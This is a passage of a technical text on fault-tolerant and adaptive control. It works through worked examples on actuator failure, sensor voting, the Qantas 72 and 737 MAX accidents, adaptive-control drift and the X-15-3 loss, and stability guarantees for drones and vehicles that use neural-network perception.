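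Surplus actuators help after a failure only if the remaining ones can produce the required combination of force and moment. If actuator 3 is stuck at zero, zero moment requires u₁ = 0, so actuator 2 must supply the whole force of 3, but its limit is 2. The vehicle can have a force of 2 with no moment, or a force of 3 with an unwanted moment of 1, so the designer must decide in advance whether force or moment matters more. If actuator 2 fails instead, (1.5, 0, 1.5) still meets the original demand.

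### Detecting a fault from residuals

The system must detect that an actuator has failed before it can reallocate the commands. The usual method is to run a model alongside the plant, give it the same commands, and compare its predictions with the measurements. The difference is called the residual, and a large residual suggests a fault.

With a steady push of 2 N, the drone's model predicts a speed of 4 m/s. If the motors lose 30% of their push, the speed settles at 2.8 m/s and the residual becomes −1.2 m/s. A headwind of 0.6 N has the same effect on healthy motors, so the alarm threshold must be no lower than the largest residual that permitted disturbances can cause. If the wind never exceeds 0.2 N, a healthy drone's residual stays within 0.4 m/s, so the threshold can be set there. A loss below 10% then never raises the alarm by itself, and only a loss above 20% is sure to raise it, since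 a tailwind can hide part of the effect.

After a 30% loss, the residual takes 0.8 seconds to pass the detection threshold in still air, but 2.2 seconds if a steady 0.2 N tailwind masks the fault. Lowering the threshold would shorten the delay but cause false alarms in wind.

A residual may also not show which part has failed. A speed sensor that reads 30% too low at first produces the same −1.2 m/s residual as weak motors. Comparing several independent measurements can distinguish the two faults. In *Resilient Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Zhang (2025) compares measurements from a vehicle's two inertial navigation units and its LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The method predicts the LiDAR scan from each unit's position estimate. In one test, an attacker had corrupted the first unit, and the scan predicted from it differed from the real one, so the method stopped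 using that unit. In another, the attacker had also added a false obstacle to the scan. The method removed the obstacle, and the rest of the scan matched the prediction from the healthy unit.

Zhang also trained neural networks to mark which states are safe when sensors may be faulty. In a mobile robot example, a controller that used such a network avoided a pedestrian that the comparison controller hit.

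### Voting, fusion and shared causes

Engineers can limit the effect of a faulty sensor without diagnosing it by taking the median of several sensors that measure the same quantity. If three speed sensors read 4.0, 4.1 and 9.0 m/s, the median is 4.1 m/s, whereas the faulty reading raises the average to 5.7 m/s. With only two sensors, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which one.

Sensor fusion combines readings to improve accuracy, usually by giving more weight to the better sensor. If two sensors have independent errors with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, the best weights are 80% and 20%, and the combined error has a standard deviation of 0.09 m/s. But if the better sensor suddenly reads 5 m/s too high, the combined reading jumps by 4 m/s. A fusion algorithm therefore needs to detect and remove faulty readings before combining the rest.

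Both voting and fusion work best when errors are independent. Suppose that three sensors each fail independently once in 10,000 hours. The chance that two fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million. If ice blocks two sensors together once in a million hours, losing two sensors to ice is about 33 times as likely as losing two to independent failures. Two sensors that fail in the same way also outvote the correct one. A fourth sensor of the same kind would help little if the ice blocked it too. Other shared causes include a common power supply, a maintenance error and common software. Three cameras that feed copies of one neural network also share its errors.

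### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down at 37,000 feet, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Most of the injured were not wearing seat belts. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, explains how false readings from one of three units passed the flight computers' checks.

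The readings were of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When this angle is too high, the wing can stall, so the computers move the elevators to push the nose down. The computers used the median of the three units for most measurements, but not for the angle of attack, because two of the sensors were close together on the right side of the aircraft. Air coming from one side could make both wrong in the same way, and the median would then be wrong even if the sensor on the left was correct.

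The computers instead averaged sensors 1 and 2, and used all three readings only to check for errors. If a reading stayed far from the median for more than one second, they rejected its unit for the rest of the flight. When sensor 1 or 2 first deviated, they also held the last good average for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next average without comparing it with the median.

This left a gap. Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down in simulation, with the following sequence:

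| Time after the first spike began | Reading of sensor 1 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | False spike | 2.3°, held in memory |
| Less than 1 s | Spike ends, too soon for rejection | 2.3°, held in memory |
| 1.2 s | Second spike, 50.6° | 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |

The computers responded to the 26° value by moving the elevator 10° nose-down, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The median of all three units would have stayed near 2.3°, because the other two were working normally. The designers' protection against one shared error had made the system vulnerable to a single faulty unit.

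Duplicate computers did not remove the problem because they used the same algorithm. Each computer had a command channel and a monitoring channel that checked it. The two channels sampled the spikes at slightly different times and produced different results, so elevator control passed to another computer. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, more spikes caused a second, milder one.

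Airbus developed the algorithm in 1991 and 1992 by changing an earlier version after a problem in flight tests. It handled sudden steps, steady drift and single spikes, and ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours where the flaw had pitched an aircraft down. The unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes among the possible failures, so nobody had a reason to test two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically examining every kind of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially during changes between modes. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit could not affect it (ATSB, 2011).

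### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS that lowered the nose at high angles of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings activated MCAS before Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

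According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the left sensor on the Lion Air flight read about 20° higher than the right one throughout the flight. On the Ethiopian flight, the difference reached 59°. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed both faults.

The design of MCAS made the consequences worse. The pilots could move the stabiliser back with a switch, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS moved it again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times in six minutes. FAA (2020), the US regulator's review of the aircraft, reports that each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. Repeated commands could therefore add up until the elevators alone could not counter them.

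Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and respond immediately. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the false reading also triggered a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews faced several apparent problems at once. They did not respond as Boeing had assumed. *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*, GlobalSpec's summary of the Indonesian accident report, includes the finding that the reliance on one sensor had met all certification requirements. That approval rested partly on the incorrect assumption about pilots.

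The previous flight of the same Lion Air aircraft had the same 20° difference. Its crew switched off the electric stabiliser control and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. The fault could therefore be survived with the original design, but only if people diagnosed it and disconnected the function in time.

The redesigned MCAS uses both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only once for each high-angle event. A new limit on its commands leaves the pilots enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. Boeing also added a monitor that compares the two flight computers and stops false stabiliser commands. The FAA now required that safe flight after a foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure.

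### One fixed controller or a switch to another

*Know the Unknowns* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes designs that accommodate a disturbance or fault directly from those that reconfigure the system in response. A fixed controller belongs to the first group and needs no fault detection, but it must work with both healthy and faulty hardware.

Suppose a controller for the three actuators adjusts its demand until the measured force and moment reach 1.5 and 0. With healthy actuators, errors fall with a time constant of one second. When actuator 3 fails, the force drops to 1 and the moment rises to 0.5. The controller eventually corrects both, but with a time constant of six seconds, because the allocation formula still sends part of every demand to the failed actuator. A controller with information about the failure could immediately command (0, 1.5, 0).

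A fixed controller can also tolerate short interruptions. Zhu and colleagues describe guarantees for software that misses at most m deadlines in any K consecutive steps. For example, let x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), where u = −0.7x on a normal step and u = 0 when the controller misses a deadline. The deviation of x from zero halves on each normal step and grows by 20% on each missed one. With at most three misses in any five consecutive steps, the deviation shrinks over those steps to at most 0.5² × 1.2³ = 0.43 of its starting value, so the loop is stable. With four misses, it grows to 1.04 times its starting value. Even in the stable case, three misses in a row increase the deviation by 73%, so any limit on x must allow for that temporary increase.

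Switching to a controller designed for the fault can restore more performance, but only if detection is fast and correct. If the actuator of the earlier unstable plant, dx/dt = x + u, fails when x is 0.1, the deviation grows as 0.1eᵗ. A backup actuator with the original limit of 1 can recover the plant only if it takes over within 2.3 seconds, before x reaches 1. A backup half as strong has only 1.6 seconds. A detector that needs 2.2 seconds, like the drone's in a tailwind, would be too slow for the weaker backup.

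A faster detector is more likely to raise false alarms. A detector that checks a residual 25 times per second makes 90,000 checks per hour. With independent Gaussian noise and a threshold of four standard deviations, it raises about six false alarms per hour. Requiring five large residuals in a row nearly eliminates these alarms but delays detection by 0.16 seconds. This requirement does not prevent false alarms from a gust that lasts a second, because the errors during the gust are not independent.

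A false alarm can take healthy equipment out of use. If the system wrongly decides that actuator 3 has failed, the largest force it can produce without a moment falls from 6 to 2. Identifying the wrong actuator as failed is worse. If actuator 3 has failed but the system switches off actuator 1, only actuator 2 remains, and it cannot produce any moment.

Frequent switching between controllers can cause instability, even if each controller alone would stabilize the system. Suppose one controller gives the closed loop x₁(t+1) = 2x₂(t) and x₂(t+1) = 0, and the other gives x₁(t+1) = 0 and x₂(t+1) = 2x₁(t). Each brings any starting state to zero within two steps. But if the system alternates between them at every step, a nonzero deviation can double each time. Keeping each controller active for at least two steps prevents this growth here, but a system that must wait before switching responds later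 to a new fault.

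## Letting the controller adapt during operation

Switching controllers after a fault works only if engineers have prepared a controller for that fault. An adaptive controller instead adjusts its own settings continuously, so it can respond to changes that engineers did not anticipate. The adjustment forms a second feedback loop around the control loop, and this second loop can also become unstable.

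### One adjustable gain

Take the plant dx/dt = ax + u, where a is constant but unknown. The controller u = −kx stabilises it when k is larger than a, but the engineer does not know how large that is. A simple adaptive controller raises k for as long as x differs from zero:

u = −kx and dk/dt = γx²

Here γ is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. The proof uses a setting that would work, k* = a + 1, and the function

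V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

The rate of change of V is (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = −x². The first term comes from the plant and the second from the update law, and k cancels when they are added. V is therefore a Lyapunov function. It never rises, so x and k stay bounded, and x converges to zero without the controller needing the value of a or k*.

Suppose a = 3 and γ = 1, and the system starts with x = 1 and k = 0. The quantity x² + (k − 3)² stays at 10. The deviation x grows to 3.2 as k rises to 3, then shrinks to zero as k rises further to 6.2. This final value is neither a nor k*, so the controller has stabilised the plant without identifying it.

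The proof allows any value of a, but it assumes that the form of the equation is exactly right. For example, if u pushed in the opposite direction, raising k would make x grow faster. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists similar assumptions for a standard family of adaptive controllers: the engineer knows the delay, upper limits on the order of the model, and the sign of the input's effect.

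### Drifting into instability

Suppose the command takes effect 0.1 s late. With a = 3, the loop is stable for any fixed k between 3 and about 13.8, so 6.2 is safe. If a constant disturbance of 1 then acts on the plant, x settles near 1/(k − 3) instead of zero, and k keeps rising. Because (k − 3)³ grows by 3 every second, k passes 13.8 after about seven minutes and the loop becomes unstable. Until then, x falls from 0.32 to 0.09, so the control would appear to improve to anyone monitoring x. The loop then starts to oscillate, which raises k further because this update law can never lower it.

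Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, found this weakness in the leading algorithms of the time. Their plant was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The controller was designed for a first-order plant, like the first factor alone. At 1 rad/s, the second factor changes the gain by less than 1% and adds 7.5 degrees of lag, so a test with slow inputs might not reveal it. At 16.1 rad/s, the whole plant's output lags its input by 180 degrees.

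The controller computed u = k_r r + k_y y from the command r and the output y. It adjusted both settings to make y follow a reference model, which describes the desired response. The settings started at k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65. With fixed settings, the loop would be stable until k_y reached about −17, which is 26 times its starting value. With adaptation, the simulations gave these results:

| Command | Disturbance at the output | Result |
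|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 s |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within 72 s |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable within 560 s |
| 0 | Constant 3 | Unstable within 1,120 s |

The update law multiplies the error by a measured signal and integrates the product. When both contain a sinusoid of the same frequency, the product usually has a nonzero average. For example, sin² ωt averages one half. A small, bounded error can therefore move a setting without limit, so the update law has infinite gain. The small-gain theorem then cannot guarantee stability, however small the missing dynamics are.

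Instability can develop in two ways. At 16.1 rad/s, the plant's lag reverses the effect of each correction, so the error grows even while the settings are in the range that would be stable if they were fixed. At 8 rad/s, the output seems to settle, but k_y drifts until it leaves that range. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so reducing the disturbance slows the drift but does not stop it.

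Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the algorithms would probably become unstable on physical machines if engineers used them as published. In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström explained the drift geometrically. When the command is constant, a line of combinations of k_r and k_y gives the same output, and a disturbance can push the settings along that line. A sinusoidal command reduces the line to a point. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that varied commands can help, but warned that the algorithms may still tolerate only extremely small modelling errors. Åström also recommended following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data" by monitoring whether the signals are informative enough and switching adaptation off when they are not.

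### The loss of the X-15-3

In 1967, an adaptive controller called the MH-96 contributed to a fatal accident on the X-15-3, one of three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft that together made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) explains that the MH-96 monitored its own output for oscillations near 0.5 Hz, where its designers expected instability to appear first. It lowered its gains when the oscillations exceeded a threshold and raised them otherwise. This kept the loop close to its stability limit to get the best performance, and pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft.

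On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded an X-15's controls during its climb. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the disturbance to an experiment on board. The aircraft's heading drifted, and it was pointing 15 degrees to the right at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. It then entered a spin at Mach 5. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was now diving upside down. The MH-96, its adaptive controller, began a sustained oscillation that prevented further recovery, and the aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, killing Adams.

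Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, spun and developed the oscillation, much as the real one had. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design that combined an optimal controller for each of ten flight conditions with an adaptive correction whose coefficients were bounded. With the new controller, the aircraft completed the flight despite the same failure, although its actuators spent long periods at or near their limits.

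They claim from this that all of the X-15's flights would have been safe with a modern controller, but the evidence is much too weak to show that. The 80% loss is a hypothesis chosen without recorded data from the flight, and the simulation did not reproduce every event. The new controller also used more measurements and allowed for coupling between the axes. Because it was not compared with a version without adaptation, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from adapting. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) attributes the loss of the aircraft to a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures, some of which affected the pilot's decisions.

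### Repairs and what they give up

Several changes to the update law stop the drift. In the scalar example, each has a cost that a short calculation can show.

A dead zone stops the update when the error is small. If k stays constant whenever |x| is below 0.2, a disturbance of 1 can raise k only to 8, below the limit of 13.8. However, the controller never removes an error smaller than 0.2. The threshold must also be large enough for the disturbance, since a disturbance of 2.5 would still raise k to 15.5 and destabilise the loop.

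Projection keeps the settings within a range that the engineer chooses. A ceiling of 10 on k stops the drift at that value, but if a rose to 11, no permitted k would stabilise the plant. Projection therefore requires prior limits on the unknown coefficients, as robust control does. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that with projection, all signals stay bounded whatever the command, for a class of missing dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. This is a weaker guarantee than accurate control, because bounded signals can still oscillate. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) extends the approach to linear plants with several states, provided that sensors measure all of them.

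A leak pulls each setting back towards a chosen value. With dk/dt = x² − 0.1k, the setting k can fall again after a disturbance. But the leak also lowers k when nothing is wrong, and in this example the system comes to rest at k = 3 with a permanent deviation of 0.55.

Normalisation limits the speed of the update. With dk/dt = x²/(1 + x²), k can never rise by more than 1 per second, so a large signal cannot change it suddenly. However, the controller takes longer to stabilise an unstable plant. In the original example without delay, the deviation peaks at 127 instead of 3.2. Normalisation also does little against slow drift, because the update is almost unchanged for small x.

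With such limits in place, the small-gain theorem becomes useful again. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) studies a controller whose estimates stay within a bounded set, and proves that the effect of each disturbance on the state decays at least as fast as cλᵗ, with λ below one. Adding up these effects gives a gain of at most c/(1 − λ). If c = 5 and λ = 0.9, the gain is at most 50, and a loop that starts from rest is guaranteed to tolerate missing dynamics with a gain below 0.02, which is a small margin. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that adaptive loops with missing dynamics, or with limits on their states and inputs, often have only local guarantees, which hold for some starting conditions but not all.

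L1 adaptive control separates the speed of estimation from the speed of correction. A predictor runs alongside the plant, and a fast update law estimates the unknown force that would account for the prediction error. The controller passes this estimate through a low-pass filter to remove rapid changes, then uses the result to cancel the force. The filter sets the robustness of the loop, so engineers can speed up estimation without sending rapid corrections to the actuators.

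In the scalar example, let the unknown force h include both 3x and any disturbance. The command is −x minus the filtered estimate of h. A filter with a bandwidth of 5 rad/s leaves 20% of a force at 1 rad/s uncancelled, and the loop tolerates a delay of 0.17 s. Raising the bandwidth to 20 rad/s leaves only 5%, but the tolerated delay falls to 0.07 s. These figures assume that estimation is instantaneous, in which case the controller reduces to

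u = −(ω_c + 1)x − ω_c∫x dt

where ω_c is the filter's bandwidth. This is an ordinary controller with fixed gains. Very fast adaptation thus makes the robustness easy to calculate, but in this example it gives up any adjustment of the gains themselves.

*Safe Learning and Control with 𝓛1-Adaptation* (Hovakimyan, 2021) lists tests on an F-16 and a Learjet. The Learjet could imitate aircraft with poor dynamics, and the 𝓛1 controller restored its handling to a safe and consistent level. Hovakimyan helped develop the method, so this is an advocate's summary, but the tests took place on crewed aircraft.

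### Adapting the weights of learned features

The scalar controller adjusted one coefficient of a known equation. When the missing force has a complicated shape, engineers can write it as

force = a₁φ₁(x) + a₂φ₂(x) + … + ε

where a neural network supplies the features φ, the controller updates the coefficients a during operation, and ε is the part that the features cannot represent. Because the force is linear in the coefficients, the Lyapunov argument carries over, except for a term that contains ε. For the 1 kg drone with k = 5, no delay, and ε of at most 0.25 N, V falls whenever the speed error exceeds 0.25/5 = 0.05 m/s. Below that error V may rise, so the coefficients can drift, as they did in the Rohrs simulations, unless the engineer adds a repair such as projection or a leak.

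In 2022, Michael O'Connell and colleagues published Neural-Fly, a drone controller that showed this approach works in flight. They trained the network on 12 minutes of flight data, recorded in winds of up to 6.1 m/s. The training method encouraged the features to represent what all the wind conditions had in common, leaving the coefficients to represent the differences. In flight, the network stayed fixed and the controller updated only the coefficients, using both the tracking error and the error in the predicted force. In a wind tunnel with winds of up to 12.1 m/s, about twice the training maximum, Neural-Fly had substantially smaller tracking errors than several established controllers, including an L1 design. The drone also flew outdoors using only its onboard sensors.

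The stability proof for Neural-Fly shows that the tracking error shrinks exponentially to a residual level. That level grows with ε, the measurement noise, how fast the true coefficients change, and the strength of a leak in the update law. The proof assumes that ε is bounded but cannot establish its size in a new wind. The tests at 12.1 m/s suggest that ε stayed small for that drone in that wind, but they do not show that it would stay small after, for example, damage to a propeller.

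Hovakimyan later proposed using a learned model to improve the main controller and an L1 adaptive controller to compensate for the remaining error. The learned model also provides bounds on this error and on how fast it can grow, both of which the L1 controller's guarantee requires.

The thesis *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (Heydari Shahna, 2025) pairs a trained neural network controller with a robust adaptive one, under two safety layers with different levels of authority. In a field test, a heavy wheeled robot that steers by driving its two sides at different speeds used this system to follow a circle and an S-shaped path. These two paths are a much narrower test than Neural-Fly's range of winds, and the work was still an unpublished manuscript when the thesis appeared.

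### When to freeze a learned component

A designer should first check whether a fixed controller is enough. In the earlier scalar example, with a = 3 and a delay of 0.1 s, the loop is stable when kb lies between 3 and 13.8, where b is the actuator's uncertain strength. If b varies by less than a factor of 4.6, one fixed k keeps the loop stable over the whole range, so adaptation can improve performance but is not needed for stability. If b varies by more, no fixed k works for all of it, and the controller has to adapt or switch between settings.

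Even a component that needs updating should sometimes stop adapting. While the drone hovers in still air, its measurements contain little information about drag at high speed, and an update would mostly fit noise. Adaptation should also stop when a sensor may be faulty, because the controller would otherwise adapt to false readings. Actuators that saturate at their limits also cause errors unrelated to the model. The redesigned X-15 controller of Dydek and colleagues calculates how much of the error comes from saturation and adapts only to the rest.

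Updating a few coefficients during operation is easier to justify than retraining the whole network, because the Lyapunov argument above relies on fixed features. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a class of adaptive controllers if the unmodelled part of the plant stays below a threshold. A larger network may reduce the unmodelled part, but its output can also change more steeply, which lowers the threshold. If a larger network reduced the unmodelled part from 0.10 to 0.05 but lowered the threshold from 0.15 to 0.04, the guarantee would no longer apply.

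Engineers can also limit the component's output, which preserves part of the robust guarantee whatever the update law does. Suppose a learned correction may add at most 2 N to the drone's push. With k = 5 and no delay, it can cause a speed error of at most 2/5.5 = 0.36 m/s, provided the total push stays within the actuators' limits. As with the bounded error of a model learned offline, this bound requires the rest of the loop to be stable. The limit also prevents the correction from compensating for a missing force larger than 2 N.

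Proving that the drone settles again requires a limit on the correction's slope as well as its size. With a delay of 0.1 s, the gain from an added push to the speed is 0.182, so by the small-gain theorem the loop is stable if the correction changes by less than 5.4 N for each 1 m/s of speed error. This holds however fast the coefficients change. With fixed coefficients, a correction proportional to the speed error could add up to 11 N per m/s to the controller's own 5 N per m/s before the loop became unstable. Allowing the coefficients to change at any rate therefore roughly halves the available range, and an engineer who wants a larger range must also limit how fast they change.

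## Closing the loop through learned perception

The limits on learned corrections are based on the assumption that the controller has the drone's true speed. If a neural network estimates that speed from camera images, the sensor is a learned component too.

### Why a perception network is not a noisy sensor

A network's error, unlike ordinary sensor noise, depends on the image and therefore on the drone's state and surroundings. A network that misestimates speed over wet grass makes nearly the same error in every frame until the grass ends, so averaging frames hardly reduces it. Because the controller acts on each estimate, the error can also steer the drone towards views that produce larger errors.

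Suppose the network is accurate up to 4 m/s, the highest speed in its training flights. At higher speeds, motion blur makes the reading fall by 0.5 m/s for each extra 1 m/s of true speed. With k = 5 and a desired speed of 4.2 m/s, the drone normally settles at 3.8 m/s, inside the training range. If a gust pushes it to 5 m/s, the network reads 3.5 m/s. The controller commands a push of 3.5 N against a drag of 2.5 N, so the drone speeds up although it is already too fast. The extra speed adds blur, which lowers the reading further. After any gust that takes the drone past 4.5 m/s, it keeps accelerating until the motors reach their limit.

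The error at 4.5 m/s is only 0.75 m/s. A conventional sensor whose error never exceeded 0.75 m/s could shift the settled speed by at most 0.68 m/s. The drone runs away because, above 4 m/s, the error changes by 1.5 m/s for each 1 m/s of speed, which reverses the direction of the feedback.

### Keeping the plant near the training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, looked for conditions under which a controller keeps the plant close to states where its perception is reliable. They assume a known linear plant and a network that estimates part of the state, such as position, from an image. Their proof combines two inequalities, in which the size of a signal means the largest magnitude it reaches at any time.

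The first inequality bounds the perception error e near the training data. Suppose that the error is at most e₀ at the training points, and that within a distance ρ of each point it changes by at most β per unit of distance. At a distance d from the data,

e ≤ e₀ + βd

The second bounds the distance from the data. If exact measurements would keep the plant within d₀ of the training points, and the closed loop turns a perception error into a deviation with a gain of at most g, then

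d ≤ d₀ + ge

Each bound relies on the other. Substituting the first into the second gives d ≤ (d₀ + ge₀)/(1 − βg), provided that βg is below one. The plant stays within the radius ρ, where the first inequality is valid, if

g ≤ (1 − d₀/ρ) / (β + e₀/ρ)

This is the small-gain theorem with an allowance for training error and planned distance from the data. The perception error then never exceeds (e₀ + βd₀)/(1 − βg). The 2019 text omits the factor β from this bound, but its inequalities imply the version given here.

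Suppose the drone has e₀ = 0.05 m/s, β = 0.3 and ρ = 1 m/s, and its training data include the planned speed. With k = 5 and exact measurements, a wind force of up to 1.1 N changes the drone's speed by at most 0.2 m/s from the planned speed, so d₀ = 0.2 m/s. The condition allows a gain of up to 2.3. The actual gain is k/(k + 0.5) = 0.91, so the guarantee holds, with a speed deviation of at most 0.34 m/s and a perception error of at most 0.15 m/s.

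With the slope of 1.5 from the blurred images, the limit on the gain falls to 0.52. Lowering k reduces the gain but also lets the wind push the drone further from the region the data covers. In this example no positive k meets the condition, so the engineer needs a better network or weaker wind.

Engineers have to estimate β from data. Dean and colleagues sample densely around each training point, take the steepest change they observe, and add a margin that depends on an assumed smoothness limit. If the samples are a tenth of the radius apart, this takes about 100 samples around each training point in two dimensions, and about a million in the six dimensions needed to describe a camera's position and orientation.

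Dean and colleagues prove that this small-gain condition is exact for some systems, although such conditions are often conservative. When a constant error produces the largest deviation, there is an error function with slope 1/g that destroys stability. In the drone example, 1/g is 1.1, and with this error function the speed reading falls by 0.1 m/s for each extra 1 m/s of actual speed. The controller responds with just enough push to cancel the extra drag, so the drone does not slow down.

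Simulations tested the method on two image sources: 64 × 64 pixel pictures of a blurry white circle, and 800 × 600 pixel dashboard views from the driving simulator CARLA. In both, the object had simple known dynamics with four states and followed a repeating path. The dashboard tests used either a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images or a visual-odometry method that matched each image to a database of about 200. Across 200 runs for each setting, the controllers that met the condition stayed near the training data, while standard designs, including LQG, drove the system away from the data until perception failed.

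The experiments support the mechanism, but they don't cover changes in the scene. The theory assumes that a given state always produces the same image, apart from disturbances that change the network's output by only a bounded amount. Rain or a parked lorry can change the image without changing the state.

### When the most accurate estimator is the most fragile

A change in weather can also increase the error of the filter that processes the network's output. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) studied a filter that combines a linear model with noisy measurements. They measured accuracy by the mean squared error under the expected noise, and sensitivity by how fast this error rises with the noise variance. They proved that among the best available filters, any gain in accuracy increases sensitivity. The Kalman filter is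 the most accurate of these filters and therefore the most sensitive.

An example with a single measurement shows why. Suppose the drone's speed varies around a known average with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and the camera adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. The filter estimates the speed's deviation from the average by multiplying the measured deviation by a number K. The mean squared error is (1 − K)² + K²R, where R is the noise variance, so the error's sensitivity to R is K².

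| Filter | Typical error in clear weather (R = 0.25) | Typical error in rain (R = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, K = 0.8 | 0.45 m/s | 1.15 m/s |
| More cautious, K = 0.5 | 0.56 m/s | 0.87 m/s |
| Ignores the camera, K = 0 | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |

The last filter has zero sensitivity, so low sensitivity alone doesn't make an estimator useful. A filter that detected the rain and lowered K to 0.33 would have an error of 0.82 m/s, better than all three. The tradeoff applies to filters that stay fixed when conditions change.

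The proof assumes a known linear system, a constant filter gain, and independent Gaussian noise that changes only in variance. Al Makdah and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulation. They compared six filters using non-Gaussian errors computed from clear and rainy scenes in CARLA, and the more accurate filters were still more sensitive. A simulated vehicle also tracked a path better with the Kalman filter under the expected noise, but better with a cautious filter when the noise variance was 25 times as large.

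The result doesn't transfer directly to deep networks. It concerns the filter placed after the network, and even there it treats the network's error as independent noise, whereas a perception error can repeat in every frame. The error can also change in ways that a variance doesn't describe, such as a constant bias in fog. The theorem doesn't model training data or the network, so it doesn't establish the paper's suggestion that more varied training data improve robustness at the cost of accuracy. A larger network with more varied data could improve both. The theorem is still a good reason not to choose a perception system only by its accuracy on familiar images.

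How much accuracy to give up for robustness depends on the task. The US research project summary *Robust Learning for Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (CPS-VO) contrasts a bomb-disposal rover, which needs robustness, with a racing drone, whose designer may sacrifice robustness for quick reactions.

### Verifying a loop that contains images

Software can compute limits on a network's output over a range of inputs, but a range of pixel values poorly describes the images a camera might produce. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a second network, a generator that produces a plausible image from the plant's state and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, that account for other variation. Joining the generator to the perception network gives a single network that maps the state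 and latent variables to the state estimate.

Their plant was a simulated Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s. Its state has two dimensions, the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. A perception network estimates both from an image of 8 × 16 grey pixels, and the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ. With two latent variables, the joined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues divided the two-dimensional state space into 16,384 cells and calculated for each one:

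1. the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause
2. all the cells that the aircraft could reach in the next time step

Following these transitions gave two guarantees. The aircraft stays on the runway if it starts within 10 m of the centreline with a reasonably small heading error. If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the set of reachable states also shrinks to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds. The result was inconclusive for some starting states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

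The guarantees cover only images that the generator can produce. It was trained on 10,000 simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for later work. They also excluded extreme values of the latent variables, where the generated images contained artefacts. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists two further simplifications. The images were reduced from 200 × 360 colour pixels, and a smaller network imitated the first generator to make the calculation feasible.

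Katz and colleagues checked coverage by finding the closest generated image to each training image. The matches were close but not generally exact, so the proof doesn't strictly cover even the training images. An engineer could close that gap with a bound on how much the perception network's output changes between an image and its closest match. The joined network is still a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

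A harder test is emergency braking, where a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a 32 × 32 pixel image. The state again has two dimensions, distance and speed. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) proved 6,536 of the 10,000 cells in the greyscale version safe and found an unsafe run in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The model's brakes can decelerate the car at no more than 7.9 m/s², so no controller could stop in time from about 32% of the starting states. Most of the failures are therefore due to this braking limit rather than to errors in perception.

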